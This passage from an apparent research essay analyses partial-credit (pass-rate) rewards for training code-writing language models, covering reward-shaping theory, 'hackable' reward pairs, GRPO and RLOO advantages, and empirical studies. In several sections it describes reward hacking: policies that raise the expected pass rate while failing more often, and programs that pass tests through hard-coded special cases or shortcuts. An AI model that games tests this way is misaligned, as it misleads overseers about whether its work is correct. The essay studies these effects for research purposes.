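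One training experiment by Yamashita and colleagues produced a policy just below this threshold. They changed the divisors in FizzBuzz from 3 and 5 to 3 and 11, so 33 was the only input up to 60 divisible by both. After training with the pass-rate reward on 153,600 sampled programs, the average pass rate over five runs was 98.07%, but the probability of passing the test for 33 was 0.03%.

### Why partial credit is not potential-based shaping

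Reward shaping, an old practice in reinforcement learning, gives extra reward for progress, but it can go wrong. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that has to ride a bicycle to a goal and also earns reward for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the learner may earn more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. They use the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the learner in state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward. For a model that writes code, the state is the task and the text written so far, and the action is the next token.

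The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, typically higher for more promising ones. The extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs it again. When these terms are added up over a whole episode, the potentials of the states in between cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an episode of $T$ steps as

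$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the total discounted reward without shaping and $G'$ the total with it. The learner's behaviour cannot affect the starting state $s_0$. If the term for the last state also vanishes, shaping changes the total by the same amount for every policy and leaves their order as it was. Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the process, any other bonus for moves between states may change which policy is best.

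In tasks that end, such as writing a program, the potential of the final state needs care. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each state's potential at the next move, so the final state's potential is never subtracted and stays in the total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this leftover term as the one that can change the best policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary, since the leftover term only has to be independent of the learner's actions.

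Partial credit for a finished program does not meet this condition. The pass-rate reward equals the all-pass reward plus a bonus, which is 0 for program A and 0.93 for program B. If the bonus came from potential-based shaping with $\Phi = 0$ for finished programs, it would equal $-\Phi(s_0)$ for both programs, since both start from the same task, so it could not differ between them. Giving finished programs different potentials could reproduce the pass rate, but only by using the leftover term that the theorem rules out.

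Genuine potential-based shaping would also not help the basic training method, which uses one total reward per program. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping adds the same constant to every program in a rollout group and leaves every advantage unchanged, so a group with no full-pass program would still produce no signal. Shaping can only help a method that uses the rewards for individual steps, such as one that estimates how promising an unfinished program is.

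Partial credit does not necessarily change the best policy. The converse theorem allows for further assumptions, and the pass-rate reward satisfies one that keeps the best policy the same, because no incomplete program can earn as much as one that passes every test. This holds as long as the model can reach that policy. If a model's only options were to write B every time or to write A half the time and E otherwise, the pass rate would favour the first option and the all-pass reward the second.

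### When two rewards can never disagree

A better formula for partial credit might seem able to remove these disagreements about policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If no change does this, they are unhackable. Ties do not count as disagreement, so a reward that gives every policy the same value is unhackable with any other. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial, and they call two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

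Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, such as the set of all policies. Containing an open set roughly means that all the action probabilities can vary a little, independently of one another. On any such set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Code generation with a length limit fits these assumptions because there are finitely many possible texts and the state contains everything written so far.

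For a single programming task, a short argument gives the same conclusion. Suppose a reward $r$ gives 1 to full-pass programs and less to all others, and gives one incomplete program $y$ more than another, $y'$. Compare a policy that always writes $y$ with one that writes a full-pass program with probability $q$ and $y'$ otherwise. The first never succeeds, yet it has the higher expected reward whenever

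$$q < \frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{1 - r(x,y')}.$$

This threshold is 6/7 for programs B and C under the pass rate. The argument works even though B dominates C, so even a reward that excludes every doubtful comparison can rank a policy that always fails above one that often succeeds, simply because it distinguishes B from C. Better weights or better tests can't remove this conflict, because it comes from averaging over programs. A reward ranks all policies by how often they succeed only if it gives every incomplete program the same score, which makes it the all-pass reward up to a change of scale.

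The problem remains when only good policies are compared. Skalse and colleagues show that their theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best expected reward. In the FizzBuzz example, a policy that writes A 95% of the time and E otherwise has an expected pass rate of 0.953. One that writes A 90% of the time and B otherwise reaches 0.993, although it writes a failing program twice as often. However, the highest possible failure rate shrinks as the expected pass rate approaches 1. By the inequality given earlier, a policy with an expected pass rate of 0.999 on 60 tests must pass all of them at least 94% of the time.

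Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies, by contrast, always allows a pair of rewards that are unhackable without being trivial or equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if all the policies lie on a single line, as mixtures of the same two programs do. The five policies that each write just one of the programs A to E form a finite set that meets the corrected condition. On this set the all-pass and pass-rate rewards are unhackable, because the all-pass reward scores the four failing policies equally and so never reverses their pass-rate order. The two rewards order policies in opposite ways only when policies can mix programs, as a language model's policy always does.

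A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are programs, so it cannot represent every possible policy, and the theorem may not apply to it directly. The short argument still applies to any model that can come close to the two policies being compared. The more important limit, which Skalse and colleagues stress, is that two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The theorem makes no assumption about the path training takes, so it proves that increasing a partial reward can reduce success, but not how often it does.

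### Selecting, ordering and calibration

Researchers usually check a scoring method by having a model produce several candidates, picking the one with the highest score and seeing how often it is correct. This is simpler than comparing policies, but Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-RM* that a scorer can do well on this check and still be a poor reward.

Their scorers are language models that judge the work of software-engineering agents without running any tests. A scorer reads the record of an agent's session and the resulting code change, then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the change is to fix the problem. The team compared two scorers on SWE-bench Verified, with 32 attempts at each task, and used the benchmark's own tests to decide which attempts were correct. They then trained agents with each scorer as the reward.

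| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from picking the top-scored attempt | +4.7% | +4.5% |
| Probability that a correct attempt outscores a wrong one (AUC) | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Result of training | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

The first three rows measure different abilities. Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first. The AUC (area under the curve) compares the score of every correct attempt with that of every wrong one. Calibration depends on the values of the scores. If a scorer is well calibrated, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. To measure calibration error, Shum and colleagues sorted the scores into ten ranges, took the gap between the average score and the share of correct attempts in each range, and averaged the gaps.

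Selecting the top-scoring attempt can hide bad ordering among the rest. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Picking the top score gives a correct attempt. But training uses all four, and an update that compares each score with the group's average of 0.625 makes both wrong attempts more likely and the correct attempt that scored 0.1 much less likely.

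The comparison shows that scorers with similar selection performance can produce different training results. It can't show whether ordering or calibration caused the collapse, because scorer 2 was worse at both. Their training data also differed. Both learned from 20,000 examples, but scorer 1 had two correct examples for every wrong one, drawn from several models and sources, while scorer 2 had four wrong examples for every correct one, all from a single source.

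A second training experiment supports the same conclusion. An agent trained with another scorer, which was good at selection but weaker at ordering and calibration, solved 21.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.0% for an agent trained with the team's final scorer. On Terminal Bench, the agents solved 15.0% and 31.3%. This comparison has the same weakness, since the weaker scorer had learned from only 5,000 examples and the final one from about 100,000.

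The best result came from combining the final scorer with tests. The reward was 1 plus the score if the agent's work passed the tests, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent did not finish. Failing work could therefore never get a higher reward than passing work, and the score mainly separated attempts with the same test result. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

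Shum and colleagues also argue for calibration on the theoretical ground that a perfectly calibrated score produces the same expected update as the true correctness labels. This can't be right in general. If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores never differ, so the agent learns nothing from them. Conversely, adding 0.1 to every score from a calibrated scorer makes them all wrong, but the change cancels when the software subtracts the group's average. Calibration can affect how strongly each attempt counts, but the scorer still has to rank the attempts correctly.

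Some ordering errors also matter more than others. Ranking accuracy, a common measure, records how often a scorer puts a correct output above all the incorrect ones it is compared with. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) criticise it for treating every mistake as equally harmful. They prove that, for a simplified policy trained on a single task, a wrong reward has a negligible effect if the policy is very unlikely to write the output that receives it. The same scorer can therefore be harmless for one model and harmful for another that often writes the programs the scorer misjudges.

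If passing all of the same tests counts as correct, the pass rate is a perfect scorer by the first two measures in the table. A full-pass program always scores 1 and every other program scores less, so the pass rate always selects a full-pass program if there is one, and its AUC is 1. Its calibration is poor, since program B scores 0.93 and is never correct. But selection and AUC both ignore the order among incorrect programs. In a rollout group with no full-pass program, that order is the only thing the pass-rate reward adds, and the entire update depends on it.

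## Whether passing more tests means being closer to a correct program

Ranking incomplete programs by pass rate is useful for training if programs that pass more tests are closer to a correct one. Researchers often assume that they are. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports the average pass rate alongside pass@1 because it "captures the degree of code correctness". But the pass rate describes what a program does on a set of inputs, and there is more than one way to measure how far the program is from a correct one.

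### What "closer" can mean

One measure of how close a program is to being correct is the number of edits needed to fix it. Another is whether it already uses an algorithm that can solve the task. The most important measure for training is reachability, which is how likely further search or training is to get from this program to a correct one.

| Program | Tests passed | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|
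| B | 56/60 | Add the branch for numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 |
| C | 32/60 | Add all three branches |
| D | 28/60 | Correct the last line |
| E | 4/60 | Add a condition, two more branches and the last line |

Programs B and D each need one repair, but B passes twice as many tests. Program C needs far more repair than D but scores higher.

Being a few edits away from a correct program does not guarantee that a search can reach it either. A program with one wrong constant needs a single edit, but if the constant has thousands of possible values and every wrong value fails the same tests, a search can only try the values one after another.

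How easily a partly correct program leads to a correct one also depends on the method. A programmer who reads program D can repair it in seconds, while a system that makes random changes may need many attempts. In the basic training setting, a language model writes each program from the beginning instead of editing an earlier one, so a partly correct program helps only if making it more probable also makes correct programs more probable. That is plausible for D, which is identical to the correct program A up to the last line. But program C is only A's last line, so a model that learns to write C learns to leave out every branch.

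### Evidence from program search

The best early evidence for partial credit comes from systems that searched for one program at a time. In 2013, Schkufza and colleagues described a system that changed machine code at random and penalised wrong output bits. They tracked one search for a multiplication routine used in cryptography. As the penalty fell, the share of instructions that also appeared in the final correct program rose. They concluded that their method works when the search can discover a correct program piece by piece.

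The form of the partial credit also mattered. The original penalty checked for each output only in the register (a small storage location in the processor) where it belonged, so a correct value in the wrong register could count as completely wrong. The researchers then changed the penalty to give such values almost full credit. On the multiplication routine, the search with the new penalty found a program that passed every test, while the search with the old penalty, given the same time, did only slightly better than a purely random search.

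Schkufza and colleagues also describe a case in which their method fails. A program that rounds a number up to the next power of two returns a value with exactly one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong on every test. Its penalty is very low, but it contains no part of the calculation, so it gives the search no partial solution to improve. On a set of 25 bit-manipulation tasks, the system failed to construct a program from scratch for this task and two others. In all three, some simple but completely wrong program produced output that differed from the correct output by one bit.

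The pass rate would not have this problem, because an output with one wrong bit fails the whole test. But a similar problem arises when the correct answer to most of the test inputs is "no", because a program that always prints "no" then passes most of the suite.

A score can also rise without real progress when a search adds special cases of the form "if the input is X, output Y". In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, Rosin (2019) searched for short programs with loops and gave one point for each correct number in the output. Ordinary hill climbing, which accepts any change that doesn't lower the score, could gain points by adding these special cases. They soon used up the limited number of instructions, and the resulting programs usually failed on new inputs. Rosin's method instead tried at least 75,000 changes before adopting the best program found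 so far, so it skipped many small gains in favour of larger ones. The larger gains tended to come from programs that also worked on new inputs. A rise of one or two tests may therefore be weaker evidence of progress than a large jump.

Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova (2020), in *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, used partly correct programs in a way closer to reinforcement learning. Their tool, Probe, builds programs from a fixed set of operations and tries the more probable programs first. When it finds a program that solves some of the examples, it raises the probability of the operations in that program.

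One of the tasks given to Probe is to remove every angle bracket from a text, using an operation that replaces only the first occurrence of a character. A program with two replacements solves the example with one pair of brackets, but the full solution needs six. Once Probe has found the short program, it favours the replacement operation and reaches the full solution within 23 seconds. The same kind of search without learning fails to find it in 20 minutes.

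However, more than 3,100 programs solve at least one of the first two examples in this task, and many contain irrelevant steps. One adds a bracket to the text and immediately removes it. Probe therefore learns only from roughly the shortest program it finds for each set of solved examples. Without this filter, it did worse than unguided search in all three domains that Barke and colleagues tested. It solved none of the 31 circuit tasks, while unguided search solved 22. Some of this loss may come from Probe restarting its search after each update.

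With the filter, Probe solved 91 of 140 tasks, and an unguided search, which tried shorter programs first, solved 84. The benefit was much larger when the researchers added many operations that the tasks did not need, with Probe solving 25 of 70 text-processing tasks and the unguided search solving 9. Partly correct programs were most useful for identifying the relevant operations, as long as Probe ignored most of them. The pass-rate reward has no such filter and favours every program that scores above the group's average.

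### Repairable programs and wrong approaches

For language models, Li and colleagues compared the pass rate with two of the other measures, the algorithm and the size of the repair. They took rollout groups of 16 programs from early in a training run with the pass-rate reward and kept only the groups in which no program passed every test, because partial credit should help most there. For 392 of these tasks, they obtained a full-pass program from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, as a reference.

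DeepSeek-R1 then compared each failing program with the reference, classified the error and estimated how much work a repair would take. A program counted as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it. It counted as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow by design.

For 318 tasks, the group of programs included both repairable programs and programs with a wrong approach. In 116 of these tasks (36.5%), the best wrong-approach program had a higher pass rate than the best repairable one.

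This shows that the pass rate often ranks the wrong kind of program first, but it doesn't show how informative the pass rate is. If pass rates were unrelated to the type of error and there were no ties, a group with 12 wrong-approach and 4 repairable programs would have a wrong approach on top 75% of the time. With 4 wrong-approach and 12 repairable programs, this would happen 25% of the time. Li and colleagues don't give the reversal rate expected by chance for their groups, so a rate of 36.5% could mean that the pass rate is moderately informative or barely informative.

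Their main example is a task that gives a grid of whole numbers and asks the program to compute, for each cell, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345 (the remainder after division by 12345). One program multiplied all the cells together and then divided by each cell in turn. This gives the right answers if no cell is zero, but the product of a large grid is enormous, and the program eventually ran out of time. It still passed 84% of the tests.

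Keeping only the remainder after each multiplication would speed up the slow program, but the division can then give the wrong answer. If the grid contains only 3 and 4115, their product is 12345, which leaves a remainder of 0. Dividing 0 by 3 gives 0, but the correct answer for that cell is 4115. A fast solution needs another method, such as multiplying the product of all the cells before a given cell by the product of all those after it. The researchers considered a second program in the same group more useful, but it contained a logical error and had a lower pass rate, so the slow program received the higher reward.

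The slow program gives the right answers but needs a different algorithm, so how far it is from correct depends on the measure. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, models trained on stricter tests tended to replace slow programs for hard problems with wrong ones, which suggests that such slow programs are also hard to improve through training.

The main weakness of the 36.5% figure is that a language model assigned the labels. Its instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced its judgement. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with four versions of the instructions and a second judge, GPT-5.4. The reversal rate stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. Leaving out the pass rate raised the reversal rate slightly for DeepSeek-R1 and from 28.8% to 34.4% for GPT-5.4, so showing the pass rate had not inflated the original result.

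With the original instructions, DeepSeek-R1 found both kinds of program in 318 tasks, but GPT-5.4 found both in only 212. The two judges therefore labelled many programs differently, even when their reversal rates were similar. Agreement between two language models also wouldn't show that experienced programmers would classify the programs the same way.

Comparing programs with a single reference also introduces error, because many tasks have several correct algorithms. A program one small fix away from a different valid solution could still be labeled harmful. The labels also don't measure reachability, which Li and colleagues examined separately by testing whether updates made the reference program more probable.

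### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

The mix of tests can also make the pass rate favour the wrong programs. Wang and colleagues measured this mix for Qwen3-8B before training, counting a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's sampled programs passed it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, more than 90% of the tests were easy. The figure was 58% for CodeContests and 57% for PrimeIntellect, another collection of programming problems. During training, many tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

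These figures include problems that the model could already solve. If more than 80% of the programs for a problem pass every test, all its tests are easy, and partial credit can add little. The CodeContests results suggest that such problems may be common. More than half of the tests were easy for 69% of problems, and only 11% of problems had between half and 90% easy tests, so most of the 69% had almost entirely easy tests. The figures don't show how many of the problems with mostly easy tests also had a few hard ones that kept programs from passing every test.

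Wang and colleagues argue that the large number of easy tests misdirects training, an effect they call cardinality bias. Their argument starts from the baseline, the group's average reward. Under the pass rate, this equals the average of the test solve rates,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the solve rate of test $j$. If most tests are easy, they supply most of this sum. The researchers conclude that a program beats the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests than average, so progress on hard tests counts for much less.

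But easy tests raise the rewards of individual programs as well as the baseline. Program $y$'s advantage is

$$A(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(c_j(x,y) - \rho_j\bigr).$$

If every program passes test $j$, then $c_j(x,y)$ and $\rho_j$ are both 1, and the test contributes nothing to any advantage. Suppose ten programs all pass the same 90 of 100 tests, and one of them also passes the other 10. That program earns 1 and the rest earn 0.9, so the baseline is 0.91 and the advantages are +0.09 and −0.01. The all-pass reward would give advantages of +0.9 and −0.1, which are ten times larger but in the same proportion. The 90 easy tests supply 0.9 of the 0.91 baseline, but they don't affect which programs become more probable.

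Easy tests affect the direction of the update only when some programs fail them. Suppose that 90 of the 100 tests have a solve rate of 0.9 and the other 10 have a solve rate of 0.1. The baseline is then 0.82, of which the easy tests contribute 0.81. At least three very different groups of ten programs could produce these solve rates.

| Group | Programs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full pass | 1 passes every test | 1.00 | +0.18 |
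| | 8 pass only the easy tests | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| | 1 passes nothing | 0.00 | −0.82 |
| Split | 9 pass only the easy tests | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| | 1 passes only the hard tests | 0.10 | −0.72 |
| Scattered failures | 1 passes 81 easy tests and all the hard ones | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| | 9 pass 81 easy tests and no hard ones | 0.81 | −0.01 |

In the split group, the update makes the only program that passes the hard tests much less probable. In the group with scattered failures, each program fails a different set of nine easy tests, so these failures cancel out and only the program that passes the hard tests becomes more probable. The result depends on how much the programs differ in the number of easy tests they pass. The share of the baseline that comes from easy tests can't explain the difference between the groups, since the baseline is 0.82 in all three.

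Having many easy tests does make such differences more likely to decide the outcome. If programs passed or failed each test independently, the number of easy tests passed would have a standard deviation of about 2.8, compared with 0.9 for the hard tests. If each program instead passed all or none of the easy tests, and all or none of the hard ones, the standard deviations would be 27 and 3. The bias Wang and colleagues describe can therefore be strong, but it depends on programs failing easy tests, not on the size of the baseline.

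Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each with a solve rate of 0.95, and one hard test with a solve rate of 0.2. A program that passes 90 easy tests and the hard one has a negative advantage under the pass-rate reward, about −0.04. They attribute this kind of result to the easy tests inflating the baseline. But the average program passes 95 easy tests, five more than this one. If this program also passed 95, its success on the hard test would make its advantage positive.

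Their remedy includes giving more weight to hard tests, but passing a hard test does not show that a program is close to correct. If a policy mostly writes program B, the hardest FizzBuzz tests are the four that program E passes by printing the same word every time. In the split group, the program that passes only the hard tests could contain the difficult part of a solution, or it could print one fixed answer that happens to be right on those ten inputs.

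## How reward differences become training updates

The last step in basic training is to turn a group's rewards into a change in the model's parameters. For one task, the update has the form

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ is a small step size and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the programs in the rollout group. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction of change that raises the probability of program $y_i$ fastest. The advantage $A_i$ sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the movement. The reward affects the update only through these advantages.

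### GRPO and RLOO

Li and colleagues compared the pass-rate and all-pass rewards under two algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out, named after an early algorithm of this type). Neither needs a critic, the second network that some other methods train to predict rewards. In these experiments the two algorithms differed only in how they computed the advantage. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

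$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In practice the software adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$, so that a group with equal rewards does not cause a division by zero. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other programs and doesn't divide:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

*Back to Basics* (2024), which applied RLOO to language models, explains that each program's reward helps form the baseline for all the others. Leaving a program's own reward out of its baseline makes the estimate unbiased, so over many groups the updates average out to the gradient of the policy's expected reward. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), this works because the samples are independent, so the average of the other rewards multiplies a term whose expected value is zero. But the estimate is unbiased only for the reward the developer chose.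 If that reward is the pass rate, RLOO estimates how to raise the expected pass rate, and a policy can raise it without solving the task more often, as the previous sections showed.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the RLOO advantage equals $r_i - \mu$ multiplied by $N/(N-1)$. For the same group and the same reward, GRPO and RLOO therefore always give positive advantages to the same programs, which the update should make more probable. Under both methods, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so whenever the rewards differ, at least one program has a positive advantage, even if every program in the group is wrong.

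### Updates for the FizzBuzz programs

In a group of four failing FizzBuzz programs, B lacks the branch for multiples of 15, C returns its input unchanged, D is correct except for its last line, and E always prints "FizzBuzz". Their pass rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

| Program | Pass rate | GRPO advantage, pass-rate reward | RLOO advantage, pass-rate reward | Advantage, all-pass reward |
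|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.93 | +1.41 | +0.58 | 0 |
| C | 0.53 | +0.11 | +0.04 | 0 |
| D | 0.47 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0 |
| E | 0.07 | −1.41 | −0.58 | 0 |

The pass-rate update makes C slightly more likely and D slightly less likely. Most of the update makes B more likely and E less likely, and B is closer to a correct program than E by every measure discussed so far.

If the group also contains the correct program A, both rewards give a training signal, but the signal for B differs between them. The table shows the GRPO advantages.

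| Program | Pass-rate reward | All-pass reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.18 | +2.00 |
| B | +0.98 | −0.50 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| E | −1.57 | −0.50 |

Under the pass rate, B is reinforced five sixths as strongly as A, and the ratio is the same with RLOO. The all-pass reward reinforces only A. It discourages B, a near miss, exactly as strongly as E, a program that prints one word.

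The arrival of A also changes the sign of C's advantage, because it raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division removes the scale of the rewards, which matters more for partial credit than for the all-pass reward. In a group of 16 wrong programs, where 15 pass 57 of the 60 tests and one passes 58, RLOO gives the best program an advantage of 1/60, or about 0.017. GRPO gives it $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87.

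Now suppose the group has one correct program and 15 wrong ones, and training uses the all-pass reward. The correct program's advantage is 1 under RLOO and again 3.87 under GRPO. Finding a correct program therefore gives 60 times the advantage of passing one extra test under RLOO, but the same advantage under GRPO.

According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, GRPO's scaling keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. But when every program in a group fails, the same scaling can turn a trivial difference in reward into a full-sized update. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why using the pass rate as the reward sped up early training under GRPO but had less effect under RLOO.

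With GRPO, a developer can't limit the influence of partial credit by making the rewards small. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast programs, gives failing programs their own rewards because groups early in training often contain only failures. A response from which no program can be extracted earns −0.05, a program that doesn't compile earns 0, one that crashes earns 0.05, and one that runs but produces wrong output earns 0.10. If half of a group crashes and the other half produces wrong output, the standard deviation is only 0.025. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by this standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as an all-pass reward would give if half the group were correct.

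The division also changes how much each task counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias, because tasks with a small spread of rewards get extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out its size for rewards that are either 0 or 1. With large groups, a small improvement on a task that the policy solves with probability $p$ has the weight

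$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The weight is 2 for a task the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. GRPO with the all-pass reward therefore already gives extra weight to the rare successes that partial credit is supposed to supplement. When the reward is the pass rate, the weight depends on how much pass rates vary within a group, so a group of programs that all fail in nearly the same way can get as large an update as a group that contains both correct and useless programs.

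### How often partial credit gives a signal

The formulas show that the all-pass reward gives no signal when no program in the group passes every test, which is the first premise in the case for partial credit. Some training set-ups add other terms, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. These can still change the parameters, but they carry no information about the tests.

The share of groups with no full-pass program depends on how often the policy writes one. If it does so 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain none. At 5%, the share falls to 44%.

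While training Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues counted the groups whose rewards were all equal and so gave no training signal. The model could make up to four attempts at each task and saw the test results between attempts. With the all-pass reward, typically 60% to 70% of groups gave no signal. With their own reward, which combines weighted partial credit with credit for a full pass, the share stayed below 25% for most of training.

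Part of that reduction comes from groups in which every program succeeds, because programs in such a group also receive equal rewards under the all-pass reward. The researchers' own reward can still distinguish these programs, because it is higher for a solution that took fewer attempts.

The second premise was that the pass rate gives a signal when the all-pass reward gives none. This might not hold if the tests for a task were so similar that programs nearly always passed all of them or none. Li and colleagues checked this by recording pass rates while they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the pass-rate reward. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates and 22.5% exactly two. Of the programs in these groups, 47.2% had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

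The pass rate therefore grades programs more finely than the all-pass reward. The 77.5% includes groups where the all-pass reward also gives a signal, such as one with pass rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, so it is not the share of groups that get a signal only from partial credit. Still, the figures rule out the simplest explanation for any failure of partial credit, which is that the pass rate is all-or-nothing in practice.

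### The gradient probe

Li and colleagues next tested whether the extra signal makes correct programs more likely. They used the same 392 tasks as in the previous section, each with a group of 16 failing programs and a separate reference solution by DeepSeek-R1. Since every program in the group fails, no update can directly reinforce a correct one, but updates can still change the probability of correct programs because the model uses the same parameters to write every program.

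The test, called a gradient probe, worked as follows.

1. For each task, the researchers computed the logarithm of the probability that the policy would write the reference solution. Programs contain many tokens, so the probability itself is extremely small.
2. They computed the GRPO advantages of the failing programs and made one small update.
3. They computed the log-probability of the reference again. An increase meant that the update had moved the policy towards the reference.

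The reference program was never part of the update. To see what a useful update would look like, the researchers repeated the test with a correct program added to each group. They were tracking the probability of the reference's exact text, so they added a rewritten version with the same behavior to avoid measuring the effect of training on that text.

| Programs in the group | Reward | Change in the reference's log-probability |
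|---|---|---|
| Failing programs only | All-pass | Exactly zero |
| Failing programs only | Pass rate | Concentrated close to zero |
| Failing programs and the rewritten reference | Pass rate | Noticeably more positive |
| Failing programs and the rewritten reference | All-pass | Noticeably more positive |

The second row matters most because it covers the groups in which partial credit is meant to help. In those groups, the pass-rate update had a negligible effect on the reference.

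A short calculation shows what such a result means. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives the effect of one small training step on the probability of another output. Applied to a whole group, the same approximation gives

$$\log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i k_i,$$

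where $y_{\text{full}}$ is the reference and $k_i$ is the inner product of its gradient with that of program $y_i$. A large positive $k_i$ means that making $y_i$ more likely also makes the reference more likely. Because the advantages add up to zero, subtracting the average $\bar k$ from every $k_i$ changes nothing:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i k_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i (k_i - \bar k).$$

If all the failing programs have the same $k_i$, the update has no effect on the reference, however much their pass rates differ. The effect is positive only if programs with higher pass rates tend to have a higher $k_i$. A result close to zero therefore means that either the pass rate was nearly unrelated to this kind of similarity or the failing programs hardly differed in it.

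The FizzBuzz programs show that a program with a higher pass rate can be less similar to A. Program D matches A up to the last line, so an update that makes D less likely also tends to make the beginning of A less likely. Program B has a higher pass rate than D, but its text differs from A's at the first condition, where B checks for divisibility by 3 instead of 15. B may still help in other ways, since it shares several lines with A.

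### Opposing updates within a group

To find out why the group effect was so weak, Li and colleagues repeated the probe on 20 of the tasks, chosen at random. For each of the 16 programs, they made a separate update using only that program and its advantage. In many groups, some of these updates made the reference more likely and others made it less likely. They call this intra-group gradient conflict and conclude that the opposing effects cancel out.

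Opposing signs alone are weak evidence against the pass rate. The effect of a single program is roughly $\eta A_i k_i$. If every $k_i$ is positive, which is plausible for programs that attempt the same task, each effect has the same sign as its advantage. Every group with unequal rewards contains both positive and negative advantages, so its effects would have opposing signs under any reward, including an all-pass reward applied to one correct program and 15 wrong ones. With a good reward, however, the effects have a clearly positive sum, so the near-zero sum counts against the pass rate.

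Li and colleagues also counted how often the update favours wrong-approach programs over repairable ones, using the language-model labels described in the previous section. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), the group included at least one wrong-approach program with a positive advantage and at least one repairable program with a negative one. By comparison, the best wrong-approach program outscored the best repairable one in 36.5% of the groups that had both.

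The group of B, C, D and E would count as a conflict, because C's advantage is +0.11 and D's is −0.11. But B, which is also repairable, has an advantage of +1.41, more than ten times the size of either. The count doesn't depend on the size of the advantages, so it doesn't show that the update as a whole goes the wrong way.

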